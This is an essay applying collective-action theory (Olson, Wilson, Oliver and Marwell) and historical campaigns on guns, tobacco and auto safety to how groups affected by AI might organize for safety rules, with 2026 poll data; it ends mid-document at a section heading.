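# How dispersed groups affected by AI could organize to demand safety

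## Why large groups with a shared interest often stay unorganized

Many people bear some risk from artificial intelligence (AI), and a few companies build the most capable systems. In interest-group politics, the people are called a *diffuse constituency*, a large set who share an interest but each have a small or uncertain stake in it and few ties to one another. The companies are a *concentrated industry*, a small number of firms that each have enough at stake to pay for political action, alone or together. Groups like these were fighting over tariffs, farm prices and pollution long before AI, and much of the theory about such contests goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a large group will normally fail to act on a common interest, even when its members agree on what they want and would all gain from getting it.

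A *safety demand* is a specific change that campaigners ask of a company, court or government to reduce harm from AI. One example is a rule requiring companies to test their chatbots for harm to children before letting minors use them. Millions of parents would each gain something from this rule, while the few companies that sell the chatbots would each lose revenue. Campaigning for or against it costs money.

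Once the rule is law, it protects every child, including the children of parents who did nothing to win it. That makes it a *collective good*, a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. This gives parents a reason to *free ride*, which means leaving the work to others and still getting the benefit. The companies have the same reason to free ride, because defeating the rule is a collective good for them, and a company that spent nothing on lobbying would escape the rule along with its rivals. One remedy is a *selective incentive*, which is a benefit only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. Examples include cheap insurance for members only and a union contract that requires workers to pay dues to keep their jobs.

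### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson worked out when a single member would find it worthwhile to pay the whole bill. Write V for what the good is worth to the group, C for the cost of getting it, and F for the fraction of V that goes to one particular member. That member's gain is F × V. Paying alone makes sense if the gain is larger than the cost:

F × V > C

Dividing both sides by V gives the condition in Olson's form:

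F > C/V

Invented numbers show how far apart the two sides of the chatbot rule could be.

| | Parents | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 million | 3 |
| Stake of each member | $20 | $50 million |
| Stake of the whole group (V) | $200 million | $150 million |
| Cost of a campaign (C) | $5 million | $5 million |
| C/V | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| One member's fraction (F) | 0.0000001 | 0.333 |

A company that paid for the campaign alone would gain ten times its cost, while a parent who did so would recover only 1/250,000 of it. Together, though, the parents have more at stake than the companies. Fifty cents from every parent would cover the campaign and bring each of them $20. But no single parent's fifty cents makes a visible difference, so none has a self-interested reason to send it.

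Olson thought that sensible parents would not contribute just because they knew the campaign would fail if everyone refused. When one person among millions stops paying, the burden on the others does not noticeably change, so nobody else quits in response and the person who quit loses nothing. He noted that even national governments, which can appeal to patriotism, a shared culture and the usefulness of law and order, face this problem, and that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions.

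The condition determines whether somebody will pay, but not how much. A member who contributes more bears the full extra cost but receives only the fraction F of the group's extra gain. If T is the amount of the collective good, the member stops where F × dV/dT = dC/dT, while the group as a whole would do best to continue until dV/dT = dC/dT. A company with a one-third share therefore stops once another dollar of lobbying saves the industry only three dollars, although the industry would still profit from spending more. Small groups therefore underspend too, and the member with the largest stake tends to bear most of the cost while the others contribute little, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

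Real lobbying is a contest, though the discussion so far has treated victory as something a group can buy at a fixed price. *Summing Up Social Dilemmas*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, models a contest in which a factory owner and 100,000 citizens lobby a regulator over pollution. An hour of lobbying costs $100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total hours. Each citizen has $1,000 at stake, for a total of $100 million, while the owner has $1 million at stake. When each side responds as well as it can to the other, the citizens have a 1 in 1,001 chance of winning.

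The formula behind that result is b/(b + π), where b is one citizen's stake and π is the owner's. It does not include the number of citizens. Under the slides' equations, the owner buys about ten hours of lobbying, while the 100,000 citizens together buy about 36 seconds. Real publics are more active than this, so the model should not be taken too literally.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

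Olson sorted groups by their members' incentive to pay for a shared good. In a *privileged* group, at least one member would gain even if it paid the full cost, as each of the three companies would. Such a group will probably get the good, though Olson allowed that it might not if every member waits for another to act first.

Suppose the companies' campaign cost $60 million instead of $5 million. No company would pay that alone to save $50 million, but if three companies paid $20 million each, each would come out $30 million ahead. If one dropped out, the other two would notice and might drop out too, which gives the first a reason to stay. Olson called this an *intermediate* group and said that theory cannot determine whether it will organize. To do so, it would need at least some tacit coordination.

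The parents are a *latent* group, one so large that no member notices whether any other contributes. Finding people, reaching agreement and running an organization also become harder and more expensive as a group grows. Olson concluded that only selective incentives will get such groups to act. He explained the big farm, labor and professional lobbies as by-products of organizations that people had joined for other reasons. He expected groups without such an organization to stay silent, and his "forgotten groups" included migrant farm workers, taxpayers, consumers and the multitudes with an interest in peace.

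Olson also wrote that his theory offers little insight into religious and philanthropic lobbies, or into committed people who work for lost causes. In a footnote, he considered utopian movements, whose members expect enormous or even infinite benefits. A minute share of an infinite benefit, or a minuscule increase in the chance of getting it, can outweigh what a person gives up to contribute. In principle, that could make even a very large group a privileged one. Somebody who believes that advanced AI might kill everyone has a similarly large stake in preventing it. But Olson doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements, and the argument can only account for people who already hold the belief.

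### Who gains and who pays: Wilson's four cases

Olson's arithmetic applies to one group at a time. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose 1980 book on regulation drew on the history of nine agencies, considered the groups on both sides of a policy. He asked whether its benefits and its costs are each concentrated on a few people or spread over many. The AI examples below are illustrations and do not come from Wilson.

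| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | A law shielding AI companies from lawsuits |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Compulsory safety tests for the most capable models |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | A rule making AI companies pay publishers for training data |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | A tax-funded agency that investigates AI accidents |

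Most safety demands on *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable AI models, fit the second row. This is the hard case for campaigners because the people who would benefit are unorganized, while the companies that would bear the burden are organized. The row is named after the *policy entrepreneur*, a person who takes on the burden of starting a campaign for a group that has not organized itself.

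The fit is imperfect because the people who benefit from AI are dispersed too. A rule that delays a useful medical tool or raises the price of a chatbot places part of its burden on patients and users, who have no more reason to organize than the parents do. To that extent, a safety rule belongs closer to the fourth row. Those patients and users are often the parents themselves. If the invented rule also cost each parent $5 in lost convenience, the stake would fall from $20 to $15, and an honest campaign has to count that. Users are still more likely to be heard than future victims, because their interests regarding a rule's burdens often match those of the companies, which can afford to argue the point, while future victims have no such ally by default.

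*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a Princeton teaching text on political analysis, tries to fix a weakness in Wilson's scheme. Politics partly determines who bears the costs of a policy, so those costs are a poor starting point for explaining politics. The chapter keeps Wilson's four names but sorts policies by whether supporters and opponents are organized. It defines an organized group as one that understands its interests, can state them as a practical program, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. Future victims of gun violence don't meet the first condition because they don't yet know they will be victims. The same is true of most of the people whom an AI accident would hurt.

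Sorting groups by how organized they are helps campaigners because a group can become better organized even when it cannot change its stake. The chapter also describes an exception, in which politicians protect an unorganized public because they fear that voters will later become angry and trace the harm to them. A dispersed group can therefore sometimes gain protection without organizing, if the harm is likely to be visible and easy to attribute to someone.

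### Do people free ride as much as Olson expected?

Consumer, environmental and public-interest groups exist, although Olson's condition, taken at face value, implies that they would be rare without selective incentives. The Princeton chapter counts 13,776 organized interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives, about twice as many as in 1981. The number of public-interest groups more than doubled over the same period, but they still made up only 4 percent of the 2006 total, compared with 36 percent for individual corporations.

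Lowery, Gray and colleagues (2004) review three decades of research in *Collective Action and the Mobilization of Institutions* and report that free riding was less common than Olson expected, both in laboratory experiments and among real interest groups. Scholars have offered several reasons: people misjudge how much their own contribution matters; they value things that don't fit Olson's sharp distinction between collective and selective benefits; and often a *patron* (a foundation, wealthy donor, government body or existing organization) pays the group's costs in place of its members.

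Lowery and colleagues used 1997 lobbying registrations in the American states to calculate, for seven sectors, what share of a state's firms or local governments had registered. About 4 percent of natural-resource firms had, along with under 1 percent of manufacturers and fewer than 1 in 2,000 construction firms. In every sector, the share fell as the number of firms in the state rose, after controls for factors such as average firm size. Free riding would produce this pattern, which means that businesses suffer from it too. They concluded that free riding alone cannot explain why businesses outnumber all other groups in lobbying.

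This corrects the simple account, but it is little comfort to campaigners for AI safety, because free riding should be weakest in an industry of three or four very large companies.

### Is size itself the problem?

A deeper objection follows from the algebra. If the number of parents doubles to 20 million, each parent's F halves but V doubles, so F × V is still $20. If the campaign still costs $5 million, no parent is worse off than before. The gap between one parent's stake and the cost of the campaign stops the parents from organizing, and adding more parents widens that gap only if the cost grows with the group.

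The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell built on this point in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). Larger groups do act less often when the cost of a collective good rises with the number of people who share it. But they argued that larger groups should act more often when the cost hardly varies, as with a law that protects ten million children as easily as ten thousand. A bigger group has more resources and is more likely to contain a *critical mass* of people with unusually strong interest and the means to act on it. Suppose a campaign needs $5 million and one parent in a million would give $500,000. Ten million parents would include about ten such donors, enough to fund the campaign, while a town of ten thousand parents would almost certainly have none.

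Unequal stakes help, and so do social ties that let the committed few find each other. A companion paper by Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, describes two things such a minority can do. It may provide the good on its own, which is most likely when the first contributions achieve the most and later ones add less. Or it may make the early contributions that draw in many others, which suits goods that yield little until contributions build up. A campaign for a national law probably belongs to the second type, since it usually achieves nothing if it stops halfway.

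Olson recognized that a large group could provide itself with a good that took few enough resources, but he dismissed the case as empirically trivial. Oliver and Marwell seem right to disagree. The average stake in a large population is a poor guide to the largest stakes, and the people with the largest stakes are the ones who start a campaign. But somebody still has to find the ten people in their argument, and each of the ten can still hope that the other nine will contribute.

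### Are concentrated industries really more active?

If Olson was right about small groups, industries with a few dominant firms should be more active in politics than industries with many small ones. Researchers have tested this repeatedly, and Hart (2003), in *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries*, judged the results mixed at best. Grier, Munger and Roberts, whose work he rated most highly, studied American elections from 1978 to 1986. They found that political activity rose with concentration until the four largest firms held 70 percent of the market, then fell as concentration increased further. They argued that firms in such concentrated industries can arrange among themselves what other industries need the government to do.

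Hart had doubts even about this study. It used campaign-finance committees to measure political activity, but many politically engaged firms never set one up. It also relied on very broad industry categories, which can hide concentration in narrower markets. The four largest semiconductor firms together held 41 percent of their market in 1992, for example, while Intel alone held roughly 80 percent of the microprocessor market. Firms also lobby for contracts and for advantages over one another, which Olson's condition does not cover.

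Later studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, Drope and Hansen (2009) studied trade associations in 1999 and 2000 and found that concentrated industries were more likely to have politically active ones. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) found that firms in concentrated sectors do more of their lobbying individually, while those in competitive sectors rely more on their trade associations. The broadest test, McCarty and Shahshahani's *Testing Political Antitrust* (2023), went against Olson's theory. In nearly a million records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017, more concentrated sectors neither had more concentrated lobbying nor spent a significantly larger share of revenue on it.

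Comparing industries makes it hard to isolate the effect of having fewer competitors, because a steelmaker and a bakery differ in many other ways. Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, followed a single industry as it changed. When two groups of car dealers merge, the new company keeps more of the benefit of any law it lobbies for, so it should have less reason to free ride, but only if both groups deal with the same state legislature. Lobbying by the industry rose by 55 to 70 percent after large in-state mergers and did not rise after mergers along state borders. Bills that the dealers favored also became about 7 percentage points more likely to pass. In states where the main dealer association increased its lobbying, other dealers and regional associations free rode on that effort by cutting back their own.

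I would not read this as proof about AI companies, which are far larger than car dealers and have other reasons to lobby.

Car dealers, however, give the clearest evidence that Olson's mechanism operates at all, and the weak results across industries suggest that other forces often outweigh it. Hart's case studies of IBM, Intel, Microsoft, America Online and Cisco suggest that these include how much attention senior executives give to politics and whether they feel threatened. A dominant firm can neglect lobbying in Washington for years, but a serious campaign for safety rules could be enough of a threat to change that.

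A dispersed group can get around Olson's condition by finding members with unusually large stakes, getting a founder or patron to pay the initial costs, giving each person a private reason to join, or building on existing organizations. It can also make winning easier by choosing a demand that the public and officials accept as legitimate, providing technical knowledge that officials need, working at a level of government where the industry is weaker, or going to a court where a few plaintiffs can act for many.

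## Finding which people affected by AI can be organized

The size of a harm is a poor guide to how easily its victims will organize. Campaigners deciding where to start can learn more by asking five questions about a group:

1. How large is the stake for each person? The largest stakes in the group matter more than the average one.
2. Can people trace the harm to a company? If so, they know whom to press, and politicians have more reason to fear their anger.
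3. Do the people know they are affected? A job applicant whom a screening program rejected may never learn that a program was involved.
4. Do they already meet somewhere? A union hall, school or church comes with names, a room and some trust, which a new group has to build from nothing.
5. Is the harm present or future? Someone living with a harm can describe it to a legislature. Someone facing a future harm has to persuade the legislature to believe a forecast.

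A campaign can tell people that a product has affected them and give them a place to meet. It can do much less when it is unclear who caused the harm or when the harm hasn't happened yet.

The answers below for seven groups are judgments about typical members. "Exposed" occupations are those in which AI can do many of the tasks. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people. Data workers label training material or screen disturbing content for AI companies, often in countries with low wages.

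| Group | Stake per person | Traceable to a company? | Aware of it? | Already meet? | Present or future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of minors who use chatbots | Small for most, extreme for a few | Usually; the chat log belongs to one product | Often only after something goes wrong | Schools, churches, parent groups | Present |
| Workers in exposed occupations | Large: a job or a wage | Weakly; the employer makes the decision | Partly | Only where they have a union or professional body | Some present, more future |
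| Writers and performers | Large: income, voice, likeness | Often | Mostly | Unions and guilds | Present |
| Targets of deepfakes | Severe | Sometimes; another person made the fake | Usually, once it spreads | Rarely | Present |
| Neighbors of data centers | Moderate: noise, bills, property values | Yes | Yes | Town meetings, neighborhood associations | Present or imminent |
| Data workers abroad | Large: pay, mental health | Partly; contractors stand in between | Yes | Workplaces, online groups | Present |
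| Everyone exposed to a catastrophe | Enormous if it happens | Not in advance | Many worry, few see themselves as victims | No | Future |

Writers, performers and people who live near data centers are the best candidates for organizing. Screenwriters have a lot to lose and belong to a union that can write AI rules into its contracts. Data-center neighbors have less to lose, but they can easily identify the building causing the problem. In PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics complained of noise, falling property values, heavy use of power and water, and rising utility bills. Opposition to the centers was 49 percent in an Annenberg poll in early 2026 and 61 percent by the summer.

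Most parents have a small stake, like the invented $20 in the chatbot example, but a few have lost a child, and some of those have sued. Bereaved parents are the natural founders of a parents' campaign, and they can reach other parents through schools.

Workers in exposed occupations outnumber most of the other groups, but AI usually harms them through an employer. A copywriter who loses a job may blame the boss, the economy or an AI company, and all three may be partly responsible. Data workers know who pays them, but the contractor that hires them can shield the AI company from blame. They also can't vote in the United States, where many frontier developers are based. Deepfake targets may know exactly what happened to them but never meet another target, because they often want to avoid publicity.

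### The largest stake and the weakest position

Together, the people exposed to an AI catastrophe have more at stake than the other six groups combined. Suppose a safety law would cut the chance of a fatal catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, and each person values survival at $10 million. The law is then worth $10,000 to each person, or 500 times what the chatbot rule was worth to each parent. For the 340 million people in the United States, that comes to $3.4 trillion, not counting people in other countries or future generations.

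Even someone with a $10,000 stake wouldn't pay for a $5 million campaign alone. Few people would put their stake that high anyway, because the figure depends on a forecast that experts dispute. The other four answers are worse for organizing. No company has caused the harm yet, and any of several might. A group made up of everyone has no meeting place or membership list, and people who worry about the danger rarely think of themselves as its victims.

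Bereaved relatives have often started health and safety campaigns, but a future catastrophe has none yet. In *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (1999), the sociologist Constance Nathanson compared the American movements against smoking and guns. Three of the seven early nonsmokers' rights activists interviewed for the study blamed smoking for the death of a close relative. Almost all the gun control leaders had direct experience of gun violence. Smaller AI accidents might lead people to start similar campaigns, but campaigns started after a catastrophe that killed most people would come too late to prevent it.

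Nathanson argued that a risk is easiest to turn into a public cause when it seems universal, comes from outside the person and falls on innocent people who didn't choose it. An AI catastrophe fits this description better than lung cancer in smokers did. This helps make the group's demand for safety look legitimate, but people still have to organize to make that demand.

### Concern about AI is high

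Polls of Americans in late 2026 found wide agreement that AI needs more control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In interviews from September 24 to 28, 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a government priority.

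The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty-eight percent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Eighty-six percent favored requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were against it. Thirty percent chose the option of halting the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

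People were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). A campaign about loss of control therefore starts with fewer potential supporters than the 73 percent figure suggests.

Concern about AI also differs by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. But Labow reported that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. That leaves room for a campaign that works with both parties, but it also means that neither party is already organizing around the issue.

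### Salience is much lower

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, give or act, as distinct from which side they favor. Estimates for AI run from 1 percent to 35 percent, depending on the question. The highest comes from an AP-NORC survey of October 8 to 12, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The lowest comes from Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), where voters had to pick a single issue. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports what senior congressional staff thought voters cared about.

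| Question | Respondents | AI | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which issues are among the most important in your vote? (several allowed) | 1,119 adults, October | 35% | Economy, 85% | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes |
| What is the biggest issue facing the country? (one only) | Voters, June | 1% | Cost of living, 29% | Echelon Insights |
| Biggest and second biggest issue, combined | Voters, June | 4% | Cost of living, 46% | Echelon Insights |
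| Which three issues will matter most to voters? | Senior congressional staff, April | 6% (with data centers) | Inflation and cost of living, 93% | Punchbowl News |

These results are compatible, because a voter who can name several issues may well include AI without leaving out the others. When voters had to choose one, almost nobody chose AI. The economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list of voters' priorities in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues.

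Data centers may be an exception. In Gallup's survey of registered voters from October 1 to 19, 30 percent rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent would oppose an AI data center in their own community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address." The Gallup question differs too much from those in the table to compare directly, but the result suggests that people care more about AI when it arrives in their town.

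### Why broad support is not a constituency

People can easily tell a pollster that they support safety standards, so a politician wants to know how many of them would vote, donate or turn up at a meeting because of that support.

Take Quinnipiac's split of 86 percent to 9 percent and apply it to a district with 100,000 voters. Suppose that 1 percent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, and 15 percent of the opponents would. A representative who backs the standards gains 860 votes and loses 1,350. If S and O are the numbers of supporters and opponents, and p and q are the fractions of each who would switch, backing the standards wins votes only if

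S × p > O × q

With this split, opponents outweigh supporters once they are about ten times as likely to switch.

The polls give no evidence that the 9 percent care enough about AI to switch their votes over it. Few voters on either side would switch now, so a politician can ignore both sides and listen to whoever is organized, which on AI is mostly the companies. Gun control shows what can happen when a policy's opponents are numerous and would switch their votes over it.

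### Gun control: strong support without a movement

In *Disarmed: The Missing Movement for Gun Control in America* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss asks why the United States had no broad gun control movement even though the public seemed to support gun control. Nathanson cites Gallup polls from 1988 to 1993 in which between 88 and 95 percent favored the Brady bill, which required background checks on people buying handguns from dealers.

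There were also many shocking shootings. Congress did not pass a gun control act until 1968, five years after President Kennedy's assassination, and the act left out the gun registration and owner licensing that President Johnson had wanted. In 1980 and 1981, gunmen killed John Lennon and wounded President Reagan and the Pope. One activist told Nathanson that his group had been "basically inconsequential" until then and grew rapidly, but that the interest then died. The *New York Times* published 62 articles on gun control in 1981, but no more than 39 in any year from 1982 to 1988. The first federal gun law after those shootings, passed in 1986, weakened the 1968 act.

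Goss's first explanation was a lack of patrons. Foundations funded environmental groups but were wary of gun control, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, Goss's research summary from around the time of the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. Foundation grants also came with legal limits on lobbying and could not be used to support candidates. Gun control groups could not get the government money that helped some other public-interest causes. The large women's federations, whose members had once supported such causes, were in decline. When Congress first considered gun control in the 1930s, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, with two million members, had supported it. By the time of Goss's summary, gun control groups had followers in the tens of thousands, while the National Rifle Association (NRA) had three to four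 million members.

Campaigners also failed to settle on a description of the issue that made the benefit personal. At different times they talked about bad guns, gun safety and an epidemic. Supporters of gun control seldom expect a law to save their own lives, but gun owners can easily picture what it would take away from them.

Goss also faulted advocates for pursuing bold national measures before they had built up local victories and members. They began by lobbying for handgun bans, which provoked gun owners and made it easier for the NRA to refuse any compromise. Nathanson's evidence fits this account. New restrictions on guns came mainly from Congress, and activists could name only two state-level advocacy groups, in Maryland and Illinois.

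Nathanson also found that the people in most danger were mostly outside the gun control movement. Young Black men in inner cities ran the highest risk of homicide, while the campaigners were largely white and middle class. Fear of crime was at least as likely to lead someone to buy a gun as to join a gun control group. Groups that wanted to ban handguns competed for money with groups that wanted to license them, and some would not share their mailing lists.

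The NRA's strength clearly explains much of this, and Goss agrees that it was strong and skillful. Support for gun control was also shallower than the Brady figures suggest. When Gallup asked in 1993 about a law allowing only the police to have guns, 25 percent said they would feel safer and 39 percent less safe. But a powerful opponent is probably not the full explanation, because the tobacco industry was also rich and well connected, and campaigners against smoking got much further.

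### Why the campaign against smoking did better

In the 1960s, cigarettes and guns were everyday products with a glamorous image. Nathanson followed the campaigns against them to the end of 1996, using interviews, archives and direct observation, and concluded that success depended on three conditions. The threat had to be credible to the public as well as to scientists. The movement had to be able to mobilize a varied set of organizations. And political openings had to come when the opponent was vulnerable.

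Opponents of smoking began with much stronger science than supporters of gun control did. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report gathered the existing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and put the government's authority behind it. Gun researchers disagreed about basic facts and about who was qualified to speak.

Health groups at first treated smoking as the smoker's own choice, so scientific agreement alone did not produce a movement. That changed in 1971, when Clara Gouin founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP) in Maryland. GASP presented the nonsmoker as the victim and clean air as a right. The evidence that other people's smoke was dangerous was still weak, but Nathanson argued that people demand much less proof when somebody else imposes a risk on them. Between 1974 and 1987, the share of Americans who believed that smoking endangers nonsmokers rose from 46 to 81 percent.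 A 1978 poll report for the industry's own Tobacco Institute called the nonsmokers' rights movement the greatest single threat to the industry's survival.

GASP also did well on the five questions. Gouin's father had died of lung cancer at 57, and friends complained about smoke in their hair and clothes. A few people had suffered a terrible loss, and many more felt a small irritation that was present, obvious and easy to trace to the smoker at the next table. Gouin called a first meeting of friends from the neighborhood and church. The local lung association then supplied space, a duplicating machine and a mailing list, and other lung associations around the country received the first newsletter. By 1974 GASP had 56 American chapters, and Gouin's budget never exceeded $10,000 a year. Nathanson describes a small gun control group, Missing Peace, that resembled GASP in most ways but had no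 equivalent of the lung association.

Polls would not have predicted the spread of restrictions on smoking in restaurants. In surveys from 1964 to 1987, support for a ban never exceeded 23 percent, far below support for the Brady bill. Yet by 1995, after a long series of local ordinances, all but twenty states had passed at least some restrictions.

The two opponents differed in their makeup as well as their luck. The tobacco industry was a handful of businesses, and the smokers' rights groups that supported it were barely disguised fronts. The NRA had a large, loyal membership that could pressure politicians at the right moment. Nathanson, like other observers, attributed the federal gun laws of 1993 and 1994 more to the NRA's mistakes, above all its break with the police, than to the gun control movement.

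Two cases can't establish a general law, and Nathanson allowed that forces other than activism may have driven the decline of smoking. AI looks more like guns than tobacco in that many people find it useful and experts disagree about its gravest risks. "Responsible AI user" sounds as natural as "responsible gun owner," while "responsible smoker" sounds odd. But the companies that might oppose safety rules look more like the tobacco industry, because they have customers but so far no mass membership that votes on their behalf. That could change if they persuaded enough users that a safety rule would take away something they rely on.

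The most useful lesson from GASP is to look for an irritation that people feel now and that comes from the same source as the larger danger. Data centers and children's chatbots are the obvious candidates, but their connection to the larger danger is weaker than it was for tobacco. Cigarettes both annoyed diners and caused cancer, so restrictions that reduced the annoyance also reduced the danger. Moving a data center to another county doesn't make the models it runs safer. Rules on testing chatbots are a closer match to the tobacco case, because they could establish that companies must show a product is safe before they release it.

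### What changed after 2012

Goss thought appealing to the protection of children was the most promising way to mobilize people against gun violence. Of nearly 50 gun control groups founded in the 1990s, 60 percent began in direct response to a shooting involving young people. On Mother's Day 2000, the Million Mom March brought women to Washington, with parallel protests in scores of other cities. Participants who came out of concern for children's safety were more likely than others to be active months later. After Newtown, Goss urged campaigners to organize women, faith leaders and police officers between shootings as well as after them, and to find new sources of money.

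Much of this then happened. The Newtown school shooting led to the founding of Moms Demand Action, which joined with a mayors' group backed by the billionaire Michael Bloomberg to form Everytown for Gun Safety. According to *The (No Longer) Missing Movement for Gun Control in America*, a post on the blog Gun Culture 2.0, a 2018 book chapter by Goss traces how the movement overcame its earlier liabilities, partly by renaming its cause "gun violence prevention" or "gun safety."

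The revival suggests that a missing movement can still appear when it gains patrons and a personal cause at the same time. The revival also took a long time, since the two main gun control organizations dated from 1975, 37 years before Newtown. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long, which is a strong reason to begin with groups that already meet.

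## Paying the first costs: founders, patrons and the consumer movement

A church or parents' group can give a campaign a meeting room and a list of contacts, but the campaign still has to pay its first bills before it collects any dues. Somebody has to learn the law, write to legislators and answer reporters, often for months without pay. Usually a policy entrepreneur does this work and a patron covers the costs. For example, Clara Gouin was the entrepreneur behind GASP, and the lung associations were its patrons.

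Founders and patrons both fit Olson's arithmetic better than they first seem to. A founder may gain a salary, a reputation or the satisfaction of serving a cause, and nobody else can free ride on those. A foundation whose mission is to protect children can count the whole $200 million that the hypothetical chatbot rule was worth to parents, rather than only the benefit to itself, so a $5 million campaign looks well worth funding. It will still compare the campaign with other ways to spend $5 million, so a founder who relies on a patron no longer has to overcome free riding but must compete with other applicants.

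### How many groups start with outside money

The political scientist Jack Walker measured how common patrons are. For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), he surveyed national associations with an interest in public policy, excluding trade unions and individual companies, and got usable replies from 564. About a fifth were "citizen groups," such as Common Cause, which anyone could join whatever their occupation. The table compares citizen groups with trade associations and professional bodies from the for-profit sector.

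| | Citizen groups | Profit-sector groups |
|---|---|---|
| Had outside money to start | 89% | 34% |
| Share of 1980 revenue from dues, publications and conferences | 47% | 89% |
| Share of 1980 revenue from outside gifts and grants | 43% | 3% |

Walker could survey only groups that had survived until 1980. If groups without patrons tended to collapse early, the 89 percent figure overstates how many citizen groups began with outside help. But that would still support the argument, because it would mean that groups needed patrons to last. Walker believed that most of the groups that grew out of the 1960s protests and lacked adequate patrons had since disappeared.

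Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68 percent received start-up gifts from individuals, 39 percent received foundation grants, 23 percent had help from other associations and 10 percent received government money. Individuals also took the most risk. Of the groups that individuals supported, 42 percent had received start-up money from individuals alone, compared with 16 percent for foundations and 13 percent for government agencies. A founder with an untested idea would probably do better to approach a rich sympathizer before a foundation.

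Walker thought that citizen groups needed a fairly large staff from the start, because their potential members were scattered and didn't know one another. But *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), based on a survey of 60 founders, lists low start-up costs among the main reasons such groups had multiplied, along with more active patrons. Email and social media have made starting a group even cheaper, but groups still need money for lawyers and lobbyists.

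A patron who pays to start a group can later withdraw the money. Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing campus organization, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers. When the group turned toward revolution, the union ended the grants, and the staff and central office collapsed almost immediately. Infighting had already weakened the group. The National Student Association nearly collapsed in 1967 for a different reason, when its members learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had funded it for years.

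Walker also found that new groups often formed after a major law instead of bringing it about. More than half of the 46 groups for older people in the survey were founded after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare. A modest early law on AI might similarly lead to organizations with a reason to defend it and ask for more.

### Ralph Nader and the safety laws

In November 1965, Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and the car industry mostly blamed drivers. Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to build cars that would protect people in a crash but chose to spend the money on styling. His first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that could go out of control in a turn. Nader had traced the harm to a company, which crash victims' families had seldom been able to do.

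General Motors hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned acquaintances about his politics and private life. Reporters found out, and in March 1966 a Senate subcommittee called in the company's president, James Roche, who apologized publicly. The scandal made Nader famous and sold many copies of his book. Both chambers then passed auto safety bills without a dissenting vote, and President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. The law let the government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects.

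Crash victims had no real organization. Nader provided the facts, the industry caused a scandal, and a few senators who wanted a consumer issue held hearings. The law passed less than a year after Nader's book came out. This is close to a pure case of Wilson's entrepreneurial politics.

Nader sued General Motors for invasion of privacy, and in 1970 the company settled for $425,000. He put what was left after legal costs into new consumer groups. Foundation grants, lecture fees and book royalties also helped fund the work. Young investigators known as Nader's Raiders worked for very low pay and published reports on agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Public Citizen, which Nader founded in 1971, raised money from small donors by mail.

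Congress passed laws on meat inspection in 1967, consumer credit and gas pipelines in 1968, coal mines in 1969, workplace safety in 1970 and consumer products in 1972. Nader campaigned for many of these laws but can't take credit for them all. Unions fought hard for the workplace law, for instance, and Democrats held large majorities in Congress. The new groups added a permanent staff who could read a technical bill, find its loopholes and explain them to a reporter before the vote.

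### How the consumer agency lost

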